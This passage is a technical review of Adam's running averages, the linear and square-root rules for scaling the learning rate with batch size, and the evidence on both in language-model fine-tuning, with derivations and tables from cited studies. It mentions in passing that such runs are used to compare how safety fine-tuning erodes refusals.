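Adam's running average of squared gradients also affects how much of the learning-rate sum a run uses. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, describe the memory of such an average by its half-life, the number of steps n after which the contribution of an old gradient has halved:

$$\beta^n = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln \tfrac12}{\ln \beta}$$

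With the default β₂ of 0.999, the average of squared gradients has a half-life of about 693 steps. At the end of a 50-step run, the first squared gradient therefore still has 95% as much weight as the latest one. The average of the gradients themselves, with β₁ at 0.9, has a half-life of under 7 steps.

This is why large early gradients keep later steps small, and gradients may well start large if the model quickly learns the format of the answers. Suppose a weight's gradient has no noise and keeps the same sign, but shrinks to a tenth of its size after step 10. By step 50, the average of the gradients has almost fully adjusted to the smaller values, while the average of their squares still includes the first ten steps at nearly full weight. The weight then moves by only about 24% of the learning rate. Marek and colleagues note that language-model training often uses a β₂ between 0.95 and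 0.98. At 0.95, the half-life is about 14 steps, and the weight would move by about 43% of the learning rate at step 50.

Giving Adam a shorter memory, by lowering β₂, doesn't make up for a learning rate that is too high. Mrabah and colleagues tried Adam with three values of β₂ and four learning rates on two of their small datasets, and plain gradient descent was more accurate in every case.

The half-life is a number of steps, so the number of examples it covers depends on the batch size. At a batch size of 1, 693 steps cover 693 examples, and one epoch on 5,400 examples lasts nearly eight half-lives. At a batch size of 128, 693 steps cover almost 89,000 examples, and the same epoch takes 43 steps, or 6% of a half-life. With the default β₂, large gradients at the start of the epoch therefore make updates smaller for the whole large-batch run, but for only part of the small-batch run. Marek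 and colleagues propose changing β₂ with the batch size so that the half-life stays the same in tokens.

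## Where does the square-root rule come from, and what does it assume?

At a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch size moves the model less. A higher learning rate can compensate, and researchers have proposed two rules for how much to raise it. For a batch k times as large, the linear rule multiplies the learning rate by k, while the square-root rule multiplies it by √k. If the batch size goes from 8 to 128, the linear rule raises the learning rate by a factor of 16 and the square-root rule by a factor of 4.

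### The linear rule

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, argued for the linear rule in plain gradient descent. They compared k steps on small batches with one step on a large batch containing the same examples. Each small step moves the weights by the learning rate times that batch's average gradient. If the gradients barely change along the way, the k small steps move the weights k times as far as the large step does at the same learning rate, so the large step needs k times the learning rate to match them.

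Goyal and colleagues called this a strong assumption and described two cases where it fails. The first is early in training, when the weights change quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. The second is at large batch sizes. On ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs, the rule stopped working above a batch size of about 8,000. Up to that size, a 50-layer image network reached about the same accuracy as at a batch size of 256.

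The square-root rule is older than that paper, and its first supporters meant it for plain gradient descent too. In *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky (2014) wrote that, in theory, multiplying the batch size by k should mean multiplying the learning rate by √k, to keep the variance constant. But in experiments with batch sizes from 128 to 1,024, multiplying the learning rate by k worked best, and Krizhevsky could not explain the discrepancy.

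Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) explained the theory behind the square-root rule in *Train longer, generalize better*. The random part of one step has a variance proportional to α²/B, where α is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so raising α in proportion to √B keeps that variance constant. They ignored the average step because it was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part.

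That argument matches single steps, but at a fixed number of epochs the larger batch also takes fewer of them. Let g again be a weight's average gradient and s² its variance across examples. With independent batches and a constant g, one epoch of plain gradient descent on N examples gives

$$\text{drift} = \frac{N}{B}\,\alpha g, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2 s^2}{B} = \frac{N\alpha^2 s^2}{B^2}$$

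Over a whole epoch, the linear rule, which scales α in proportion to B, preserves both the drift and the random movement, while the square-root rule preserves neither. Malladi and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) with correcting the theory.

The experiments only partly supported the rule. In one of Hoffer and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096 cut accuracy from 92.8% to 86.1%. Applying the square-root rule raised it only to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 93.1% when they also changed the network's normalisation and trained for as many updates as the small-batch run. They reported that the linear rule worked less well than the square-root rule on this dataset.

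### Why Adam needs a smaller correction

Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates, a batch k times as large has gradients about √k times smaller, so this division makes the steps about √k times larger relative to the gradient. Plain gradient descent needs a learning rate k times as large for the same change in batch size. With Adam, the division already accounts for √k of that factor, so the learning rate only has to grow by the remaining √k.

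*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) gives this explanation and credits the rule to Hardin (2017). In its experiments, which trained agents to play 16 video games, the square-root rule worked clearly better than the linear rule. McCandlish and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018, but cautioned that at a β₂ of around 0.999, Adam's average of squared gradients may adapt too slowly to a sudden change in noise, which would move the right correction back towards k. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) repeats this point for increases in batch size during a run, and calls square-root scaling a local approximation.

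### The derivation for a linear loss

Malladi and colleagues gave the rule for Adam a stronger theoretical basis in 2022. They began with a linear loss, for which the average gradient g is the same for all weights. Batch gradients vary around g with standard deviation σ = s/√B. For simplicity, they used RMSprop, which divides by the typical gradient size as Adam does but doesn't average the gradients themselves.

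After enough steps, the running average of squared gradients settles near g² + σ². With a decay rate close to 1 it hardly fluctuates, so it can stand in as a constant. If σ is much larger than g, its square root is approximately σ, and each step equals the batch gradient times α/σ. The average step is then αg/σ, and its variance is (α/σ)² × σ², or α². Because the steps are independent, their averages and variances add up. After S steps, the weight has moved by an amount with

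$$\text{mean} = \frac{S\alpha g}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{variance} = S\alpha^2$$

(The movement is in the direction opposite the gradient.) A run at another batch size ends up in the same distribution only if both quantities stay fixed. Fixing the variance makes S proportional to 1/α². Putting that into the mean leaves g/(ασ), so α must be proportional to 1/σ. Since σ falls as 1/√B,

$$\alpha \propto \sqrt{B}, \qquad S \propto \frac{1}{B}$$

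If the number of steps is proportional to 1/B, the number of epochs is fixed. When the batch size quadruples, the learning rate doubles and σ halves, so the drift and variance per step both quadruple. Taking a quarter as many steps therefore leaves the total drift and variance unchanged.

### What the theorem proves

Real losses are not linear, so Malladi and colleagues extended the argument with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a point that moves continuously with a drift and a random push at every instant. They proved that Adam's path stays close to the path of one such equation, in which each step lasts α² units of time. Their scaling rule leaves the equation unchanged, so runs at the two batch sizes stay close to the same continuous path and therefore to each other.

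The proof measures closeness with a function f of the optimizer's state, such as the size of the gradient at the current weights. After the same number of examples, the average of f over repeated runs differs between batch sizes B and kB by at most

$$C\,(1+k)\,\alpha^2$$

The constant C doesn't depend on the learning rate, so the bound tightens as the learning rate falls. But the proof doesn't give a value for C, so nobody can use the bound to calculate the difference for a particular run. The bound also applies only to averages over runs, and only for smooth functions. Malladi and colleagues note that accuracy is not differentiable, so the theory doesn't cover it, and the same applies to an attack success rate.

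Several other conditions matter for short runs. Noise must dominate the gradient, and extreme gradients must not be too common. The theorem assumes a constant learning rate, although the paper's experiments used schedules. For Adam, it applies only after an initial phase and assumes that the two runs are in the same state when that phase ends. A 50-step run may finish during that phase.

The proof also uses a slightly altered Adam, whose denominator uses only squared gradients from before the current step. In the paper's image experiments, this change lowered accuracy by only about 1%. The change could matter more in a five-step run, because ordinary Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate α, however noisy the gradient.

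Other continuous descriptions are possible besides Malladi and colleagues' equation. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives several regimes and finds that the square-root rule belongs to one of them. Another regime keeps the squared average gradient in Adam's denominator, whereas Malladi and colleagues' equation has only the noise there.

### The full rule changes four settings

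The rule that Malladi and colleagues proved adjusts more than the learning rate. For a batch k times as large, the new settings are

$$\alpha' = \sqrt{k}\,\alpha, \qquad \beta_1' = 1 - k(1-\beta_1), \qquad \beta_2' = 1 - k(1-\beta_2), \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The quantity 1 − β is the newest gradient's weight in a running average. Multiplying it by k makes the average cover about 1/k as many steps, and therefore about as many examples as before. ε is reduced because the typical gradient also gets smaller.

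The change to β₁ sets a limit on k. The table starts from Adam's defaults of 0.9 and 0.999.

| Increase in batch size (k) | Learning rate multiplied by | New β₁ | New β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.2 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 4 | −0.6 (impossible) | 0.984 |

Increasing the batch size tenfold lowers β₁ from 0.9 to zero, which leaves Adam without momentum, the carry-over from earlier gradients. Beyond tenfold, such as going from a batch size of 8 to 128, β₁ would have to be negative, so the full rule has no valid settings. The rule always has valid settings when the batch size decreases. For example, going from 128 to 8 raises β₁ from 0.9 to 0.99375.

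People who apply "the square-root rule" to fine-tuning by changing only the learning rate are therefore using a different rule from the theorem's. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) proposes a less drastic change for AdamW. It multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by √k instead of k, so a tenfold larger batch lowers β₁ only to about 0.68, and it also scales the weight decay setting. The two rules agree on the learning rate but differ on the rest because Malladi and colleagues keep the whole path of training the same, while the later rule preserves a theoretical upper bound and the relative speeds of the weights and Adam's two averages.

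### What the experiments tested

Malladi and colleagues tested the full rule on two image datasets and on two language models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points across batch sizes from 256 to 16,384. On ImageNet, with the usual ε, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points from about 74% as the batch size rose from 256 to 32,768. For RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, the logarithm of perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) stayed within 0.1 of 2.1 at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192. Results for a smaller GPT model were similarly consistent.

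They also tried partial versions of the rule on CIFAR-10, including one that changed only the learning rate. Changing all four settings worked best at every batch size, and changing all but β₂ came closest. A linear rule that also adjusted β₁ and β₂ reached similar final accuracy on CIFAR-10, though its training curve followed the small-batch run less closely. On ImageNet, the linear rule caused a large drop in accuracy.

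These results support the rule, but under conditions far from small-data fine-tuning. The baseline runs took between 12,500 and 450,360 steps, and even the shortest large-batch runs took about 1,500. The baseline β₁ was 0.999 for images and 0.99375 or 0.9875 for the language models, so β₁ stayed well above zero even at the largest batch sizes. In the image experiments, batches were drawn independently at random, as the theory assumes. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned their RoBERTa models on standard language tasks, but they searched for the best batch size, learning rate and number of epochs instead of applying the rule.

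They also checked whether noise dominated the gradient on CIFAR-10. It did at small batch sizes, but at large ones it did so only towards the end of training. The rule still kept accuracy within 3 points, so in runs of thousands of steps it can evidently work even when this assumption doesn't fully hold.

### When the examples agree

In a small, narrow dataset, the shared gradient may outweigh the noise from the start. Adam's denominator is then close to |g| instead of σ, and the movement per epoch falls as 1/B. Matching that movement with a batch k times as large requires a learning rate k times as large, which is the linear rule.

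With a linear loss, the linear rule also preserves the random movement in this case. The variance after S steps is Sα²σ²/g², and the changes in S, α² and σ² cancel. Adam behaves here like plain gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each weight's gradient.

No theorem like the one behind the square-root rule supports this calculation. Malladi and colleagues show that no stochastic differential equation can approximate the optimizer when the gradient dominates the noise. Such an equation describes what happens as the learning rate shrinks towards zero. For any randomness to remain in that limit, the noise has to grow as the learning rate shrinks, so it would eventually be at least as large as the gradient.

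Large steps can also cause a problem that does not arise with a linear loss. When gradient noise is low, Adam's steps do not necessarily shrink as the model approaches a minimum, so the weights can keep jumping back and forth across it. *Seesaw* (2025), which studies increasing the batch size instead of reducing the learning rate, uses an example of this kind and conjectures that, under Adam, batch size increases beyond a certain point cannot replace learning rate reductions.

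Matching the movement of two runs is also a different goal from finding the best learning rate for each. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a revised theory for Adam in which the best learning rate starts to fall once the batch size passes the gradient noise scale. Matching movement in that range requires a higher learning rate, so making two runs equally strong may mean that one of them trains less well.

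### Noise in small, shuffled datasets

The derivation assumes that noise variance falls as 1/B without limit. With shuffled batches, it falls faster. Boresta, De Santis and Lucidi (2025), in *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling*, prove that the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s^2}{B}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}$$

With 5,400 examples and a batch size of 128, the extra factor is 0.98 and hardly matters. With 100 examples, it is 0.91 at a batch size of 10, 0.51 at 50 and zero at 100. Increasing the batch size from 10 to 50 therefore cuts σ by a factor of 3, rather than the 2.2 that the square-root rule assumes. At a batch size of 100, the assumption that noise dominates cannot hold because there is no noise left.

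Shuffling also makes the steps depend on one another. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the batches' gradients average out to the gradient over the whole dataset, so their noise adds up to zero. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate the correlation between the noise in any two batches of an epoch as −1/(M − 1), where M is the number of batches. This is −0.11 for ten batches and −1 for two, which means the second batch's noise is the exact opposite of the first's. They confirmed the pattern late in the training of an image network with 1,000 batches per epoch.

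The derivation gets the variance Sα² by adding up the variances of independent steps. In a shuffled run with a linear loss and a constant denominator, the random movement would cancel at the end of every epoch. The rule preserves both drift and variance, but in this case only the drift would be left to match.

### From 50 steps to five

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes on 100 examples for five epochs at a batch size of 10, as Qi and colleagues did in their largest run on harmful examples, with a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. To use a batch size of 100 instead, the researcher multiplies the learning rate by √10.

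| | Batch size 10 | Batch size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 50 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1.58×10⁻⁴ |
| Learning-rate sum | 2.5×10⁻³ | 7.9×10⁻⁴ |

The learning-rate sum falls by more than two thirds, although the researcher has followed the rule and both runs see every example five times. When the batch size grows by a factor of k and the number of epochs stays fixed, the square-root rule divides the sum by √k. This is harmless if noise kept the weights in the small-batch run from moving more than a small fraction of the distance the sum allowed, but not if the examples were pushing the weights in a consistent direction.

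The next table combines the movement formula with Boresta and colleagues' variance to show how much a weight's expected movement over the five epochs depends on the noise ratio s²/g².

| s²/g² | Batch size 10 | Batch size 100, rescaled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4×10⁻³ | 7.9×10⁻⁴ | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.8×10⁻³ | 7.9×10⁻⁴ | 0.44 |
| 50 | 1.1×10⁻³ | 7.9×10⁻⁴ | 0.74 |
| 99 | 7.9×10⁻⁴ | 7.9×10⁻⁴ | 1 |
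| 500 | 3.7×10⁻⁴ | 7.9×10⁻⁴ | 2.2 |

The two runs match only at a ratio of 99, which is N − 1. This is also about the ratio to expect if the 100 examples have nothing in common for this weight and g is nonzero only by chance. If the examples agree more than that, the rescaled run moves the weight less than the original did, by up to a factor of √10. It moves the weight further when the gradients happen to cancel almost perfectly. No single learning rate can make the two runs match on every weight. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified loss, in which directions with different curvature and noise can favour different scaling rules.

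The movement formula and the derivation of the square-root rule are both rough over so few steps. The derivation treats the average of squared gradients as a constant, but if noise dominates and is normally distributed, the standard deviation of that average is 20% of its mean for 50 independent gradients and 63% for five. Treating training as a continuous path also requires each step to be a tiny part of the run, but each step of the five-step run is a fifth of it.

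*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for plain gradient descent with steps that are not tiny, the standard continuous approximation leaves out a term proportional to the squared average gradient. This term is largest where the examples agree, and it is of the same order in the learning rate as the random term the approximation keeps. In the paper's simplest example, the approximation predicts that the weights settle into a stable spread over a range of learning rates where, in the actual algorithm, the spread grows exponentially. The paper doesn't analyse Adam.

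The full rule would also set β₁ to zero and β₂ to 0.99 in the five-step run. If the researcher leaves β₁ at 0.9, the first gradient still makes up 16% of the average used for the last step, compared with less than 0.1% in the 50-step run. The last update would then partly repeat a correction suited to the model's initial weights.

The linear rule would set the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁴ and keep the learning-rate sum at 2.5×10⁻³. For weights that the examples push in the same direction, it would closely match the original run's movement, as long as the gradient stays about the same. But the original run recalculates the gradient ten times per epoch, while the new one would take a single step ten times as large, using only the gradient at the start of the epoch. Goyal and colleagues' warning about the first steps of training therefore applies to the entire run.

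## Does the square-root rule hold when language models are fine-tuned?

If the square-root rule held at every learning rate, the best learning rate would rise with the square root of the batch size. Researchers have therefore mostly tested the rule by trying many learning rates at each batch size to find the best one. Their results for fine-tuning are inconsistent. In a sweep on 5,000 examples, the best learning rate hardly changed between batch sizes of 8 and 64. In another, on 100,000 examples, it rose about threefold between batch sizes of 16 and 128, close to the 2.8-fold rise the rule predicts.

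### A sweep on 5,000 examples

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They trained each model separately on four business customers' datasets, for one epoch of 5,000 examples, and judged the runs by their loss on held-out examples. The main runs used LoRA, with five learning rates from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻³ and batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64, which give 625, 313, 157 and 79 steps per epoch.

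Under the square-root rule, the best learning rate should rise by 0.15 in log₁₀, or 41%, each time the batch size doubles. It rose by 0.07, or about 17%, for the smaller Qwen models and didn't rise at all for the Llama models. From batch size 8 to 64, the smaller Qwen models' best rate therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.8.

The grid of learning rates was too coarse to settle the question. Neighbouring rates were about a factor of three apart, slightly more than the entire rise that the rule predicts between batch sizes of 8 and 64. If the true best rate rose from 6×10⁻⁴ to 1.7×10⁻³, in line with the rule, 10⁻³ would be the closest of the five tested rates at both batch sizes, and the sweep would show no change. Averaging over 36 combinations of model and dataset solves this problem only if the true best rates are spread evenly between the grid points. They may well not be,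 because 10⁻³ was at or near the best almost everywhere. Using it for every run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with choosing the best rate each time.

Instability also limited how far the best learning rate could rise. None of the 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs at 3×10⁻³, the next rate above 10⁻³, improved on the original model. If the best rate was already 10⁻³ at a small batch size, it therefore could not rise at a larger one. The full fine-tuning runs add little evidence because they used only two batch sizes, 16 and 64, and a similarly coarse grid of learning rates.

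All three authors work for Baseten, which sells training services and published the study beside an advertisement for its training product. The datasets are private, so other researchers can't repeat the sweep. A finer grid on public data would be a useful check, especially because few other sweeps use so little data.

### Batch sizes down to one

Marek and colleagues found an even weaker relationship between batch size and the best learning rate when training from scratch. They trained a model with 30 million active weights on 600 million tokens of web text, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. At each batch size, they searched for the best combination of learning rate, β₁ and β₂. Between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, the best learning rate rose only about threefold, while the square-root rule predicts a factor of 32. Over the same range, the number of steps fell from about 1.17 million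 to about 1,140.

The factor of three is imprecise because the best learning rate at a batch size of one is hard to pinpoint. At that batch size, the model reached nearly its lowest loss at every learning rate in the search. At large batch sizes, the loss rose sharply when the learning rate was wrong.

The results agree much better with the theory on β₂. For a batch k times as large, the constant half-life in tokens that Marek and colleagues recommend means

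$$\beta_2' = \beta_2^{\,k}$$

Malladi and colleagues derived the rule β₂′ = 1 − k(1 − β₂), which is nearly the same when k(1 − β₂) is small. The table starts from a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 16.

| Batch size | Constant half-life | Malladi and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9968 | 0.9969 |
| 4 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | −2.2 (impossible) |

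The two rules give different values of β₂ only when the memory is as short as a few steps, and the half-life version always gives a valid setting. The theory would also change β₁, from 0.9 at a batch size of 1,024 to 0.9999 at a batch size of one, but in the experiments 0.9 worked well at every batch size.

Leaving β₂ unchanged can distort a comparison of batch sizes. In a 2024 experiment by Xiao, which kept β₂ at 0.95, batch sizes of 16 and 32 did worse than 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment but adjusted β₂ to keep its half-life constant, and the small batches did as well as the large ones.

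All of these results come from pretraining. The same paper includes one fine-tuning experiment, which trained a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems for five epochs. Adam worked at a batch size of one as well as at 16, with β₂ raised from 0.95 to 0.997. The researchers tried eight learning rates for each method but didn't report how the best one changed with batch size. The experiment supports the advice on β₂ but can't test the square-root rule.

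### A closer match on 100,000 examples

The most detailed evidence on fine-tuning comes from Lee, Ko and colleagues' *Learning Rate Matters* (2026). They trained Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 mathematics examples with LoRA and four of its variants, averaging three runs per setting. Each learning rate was 1.8 times the one below it, a much finer grid than in the 5,000-example sweep. Their batch sizes were 16, 64 and 128, so one epoch takes 6,250, 1,563 or 782 steps.

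When the batch size increased from 16 to 128, the best learning rate rose by a factor of 3.2 for all four variants. The square-root rule gives a factor of 2.8, and 3.2 is the closest to it that the grid of learning rates allows. For plain LoRA, the best rate rose by a factor of 5.6, from 2×10⁻⁴ to 1.1×10⁻³. But at a batch size of 16, plain LoRA did practically as well at 3.6×10⁻⁴, with an accuracy of 19.9% instead of 20.0%, and the increase from that rate is also a factor of 3.2. Lee and colleagues describe the best learning rate as proportional to batch size, citing work on plain gradient descent. If it were proportional, it would have risen by a factor of eight, so their numbers fit the square-root rule better.

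The paper reports accuracy at every learning rate tested, so we can check whether pairs of runs match, which is closer to what the theory predicts. The next table does this for plain LoRA. The learning rate in its last column is 3.2 times the one in its first.

| Learning rate at batch size 16 | Accuracy, batch size 16 | Accuracy, batch size 128, same rate | Accuracy, batch size 128, rate × 3.2 |
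|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 9.8% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 11.2% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| 3.6×10⁻⁵ | 13.6% | 9.4% | 13.7% |
| 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 15.5% | 11.4% | 15.9% |
| 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 18.4% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 20.0% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| 3.6×10⁻⁴ | 19.9% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 18.0% | 19.6% | 17.0% |
| 1.1×10⁻³ | 11.7% | 20.3% | 0.1% |

In each of the first six rows, the larger batch gives accuracy four to five percentage points lower when the learning rate is unchanged. Raising the rate by a factor of 3.2 removes nearly all of that gap. The four LoRA variants show the same pattern. Across all five methods and the six lowest learning rates, accuracy with the larger batch at the raised rate is always within 0.7 points of accuracy with the smaller batch at the original rate.

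The linear rule would have raised the learning rate too much. It calls for a factor of eight, and the nearest multiples on the grid are 5.6 and 10. Applied to the first row, these multiples give accuracies of 11.4% and 13.7% at a batch size of 128, compared with 9.8% in the original run.

The larger-batch run in each pair takes an eighth as many steps at 3.2 times the learning rate, so its learning-rate sum is about 40% of the other run's. The two runs still reach equal accuracy except at the highest learning rates, as the theory predicts when noise dominates the gradient, which it plausibly does on 100,000 varied problems. In the last row, the small-batch run answers 11.7% of the questions correctly, while the larger-batch run answers almost none.

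This is good evidence that the rule can work in fine-tuning, even when only the learning rate changes and β₁, β₂ and ε stay the same. But the shortest of these runs still took hundreds of steps, and accuracy on the training task is only one measure of strength.

### When the best rate rises and then falls

Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that Adam's best learning rate first rises with batch size and then falls. They explain this in terms of the best length for a single step. A longer step makes more progress along the gradient, but the gradient changes as the weights move, so a step that is too long overshoots.

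In a small batch, noise decides the direction in which many of the weights move. Their movements are largely unrelated, so their combined effect on the model's outputs partly cancels. A somewhat larger batch makes more weights move in the right direction, and a longer step pays off. As the batch grows further, weights that affect the same outputs increasingly move together. Their effects add up, the model overshoots sooner, and the best step gets shorter. Li and colleagues' approximation for the best learning rate is

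$$\alpha^*(B) = \frac{2\,\alpha_{\max}}{\sqrt{B_0/B} + \sqrt{B/B_0}}$$

Here B₀ is the batch size at which the best rate peaks, and α_max is that peak rate. When B is far below B₀, the first square root dominates the denominator, so the best rate is proportional to √B, as in the square-root rule. Near the peak, the best rate changes little, staying within 20% of its maximum between B₀/4 and 4B₀, a sixteenfold range of batch sizes.

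In a sweep around the peak, the best learning rate would therefore barely change with batch size. If B₀ were about 23, the best rate would be the same at batch sizes of 8 and 64 and at most 14% higher in between. This could explain the Llama result in the 5,000-example sweep, although O'Neill and colleagues did not measure B₀.

Li and colleagues also found that the peak moves to larger batch sizes as training progresses, so short runs may reach it at smaller batch sizes than long ones. This would help explain why the result was flat on 5,000 examples but rising on 100,000.

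In a separate study from *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee and Lee saw the same rise and fall when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA. They trained for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics examples and chose the best learning rate at each batch size from values mostly two to two and a half times apart. They used a single random seed and didn't test a mechanism. The fall could also be due to larger batches taking fewer optimizer steps, because every run used the same number of examples.

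In another experiment, Lee and Lee fixed every run at 200 steps. Larger batches gave higher accuracy up to a threshold and then stopped helping. They concluded that large batches did poorly in the one-epoch runs partly because they had too few updates. But the fixed-step runs with larger batches also used more examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate batch size either.

### LoRA in short runs

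LoRA adds another reason for the best learning rate to change with batch size. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025; the research behind the Hugging Face guide of the same name) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes. As batch size grew, LoRA's loss increased more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher LoRA rank didn't help.

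Schulman and colleagues suspect that the cause is LoRA's use of a matrix product, BA. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first. As B grows, changes to A have more effect, and the model changes faster at the same learning rate. A short run may end before this happens, so they suggest a LoRA learning rate about 15 times that of full fine-tuning for runs of under roughly 100 steps, and 10 times for longer ones. They call the evidence for the higher figure anecdotal.

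Larger batches shorten a one-epoch run, which could raise LoRA's best learning rate by a factor of up to 1.5 even if gradient noise played no part. In the 5,000-example sweep, the run shortens from 625 steps to 79 as the batch size grows, and the smaller Qwen models' best learning rate rises by a factor of 1.6. LoRA's start-up could account for most of that rise.

Tuning the learning rate doesn't fully compensate for very large batches. Lee and colleagues extended their experiments to a batch size of 512 and found that the highest accuracy both plain LoRA and one of its variants could reach began to fall at 256.

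Thinking Machines writes in its Tinker documentation that the learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size when batches are small, but that this "doesn't always hold" in fine-tuning. It gives no measurements to show when the rule fails. Its formula for the recommended learning rate depends on the model's size and family and on whether the user trains with LoRA, but not on the batch size. Thinking Machines reports that this formula gave losses less than 0.5% above the best ones found in searches that included different batch sizes. The best learning rate could still depend on the batch size, because the loss often changes very little near the best learning rate.

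### Why the theory and the sweeps can both be right

The square-root rule is meant to reproduce an existing run at a different batch size. *How to Scale Hyperparameters as Batch Size Increases* (2024) presents it as a way to spread training over more GPUs without hurting performance. The best runs in a sweep, however, may have followed quite different training trajectories.

This distinction doesn't remove the conflict entirely. If the rule matched runs at every learning rate, the whole curve of loss against learning rate would shift by a factor of √k, including its lowest point. If the sweep accurately measured a smaller shift in the best rate, the rule fails for at least some learning rates. It probably fails near the best rate, which is often not far below the rates at which training becomes unstable. Malladi and colleagues' bound on the difference between two runs grows with the square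 of the learning rate, so it gives the weakest guarantee at these high rates.

The results on 100,000 examples fit this account. Plain LoRA's accuracy fell below 2% at a learning rate of 2×10⁻³ with a batch size of 16, and at 3.6×10⁻³ with batch sizes of 64 and 128. The limit on usable learning rates therefore less than doubled, while the best rate at least tripled. At even larger batch sizes, the rate needed to reproduce a small-batch run could exceed that limit.

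Marek and colleagues offer a related explanation: the gradient becomes a poorer guide over the longer steps that a large-batch run needs.

The best runs at different batch sizes also reach different losses. O'Neill and colleagues found that, over one epoch, smaller batches took more steps and reached lower loss. If the rule had worked for the best small-batch run, a run with a batch k times larger and a learning rate √k times higher would have reached the same loss. The ratio between the best learning rates at two batch sizes therefore can't be used to convert a run at one batch size into an equally strong run at the other.

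A test of learning-rate schedules supports this reading. O'Neill and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with a constant learning rate instead of one that fell along a cosine curve, which roughly doubles the learning-rate sum. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the constant schedule lowered the loss in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.018 nats. At 10⁻³, the best rate with the cosine schedule, it raised the loss in all six, by an average of 0.045 nats. The best rate in a sweep therefore depends both on how far the whole run moves the weights and on how large the steps still are at the end of training.

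### Equal strength instead of best performance

Advice about the best learning rate can mislead a researcher who wants two equally strong runs. Suppose the researcher trains on 5,000 examples for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻³, once with a batch size of 8 and once with 64. O'Neill and colleagues' results imply that both runs should come close to the lowest loss possible at their batch size. But the batch-size-8 run takes eight times as many steps, so its learning-rate sum is eight times as large. The movement formula implies that it moves a typical weight between 2.8 and 8 times as far. If the model from that run then refuses fewer harmful requests, the extra movement could be the reason.

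A run with a batch k times as large needs between √k and k times the original learning rate to match the original run, provided the batches are close to independent random draws.

| Change in batch size | Multiply the learning rate by (noisy gradients) | Multiply the learning rate by (consistent gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 64 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 16 to 128 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 128 to 16 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 128 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

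Lee and colleagues' results support the square-root end of the range for large, varied datasets. For a few dozen similar examples, the theory supports the other end, but none of these studies tested such runs. The two ends differ by a factor of 2.8 when batch size changes eightfold and by a factor of four when it changes sixteenfold.

Converting a large-batch run to a smaller batch size is safer than the reverse. The smaller batch needs a lower learning rate, which keeps the run away from instability, and it spreads the same movement over more steps. In the table of LoRA results, the large-batch run at 2×10⁻³ reached 17.0%, and the matching small-batch run at 6.3×10⁻⁴ reached 18.0%. When a small-batch run at 1.1×10⁻³ was converted to the large batch, the large-batch run collapsed.

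Task accuracy and safety behaviour were almost uncorrelated in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, so two models with similar accuracy may still differ in safety. A researcher who rescales the learning rate therefore has to compare the two models' outputs on the prompts that matter.

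## Do more epochs make fine-tuning stronger?

An extra epoch adds optimizer steps and repeats examples the model has already seen. The added steps usually move the weights further, but repetition changes their effect because the model has already partly learned those examples. Most published comparisons of one epoch with five vary both the number of steps and the amount of repetition, so they can't show which one caused a difference.

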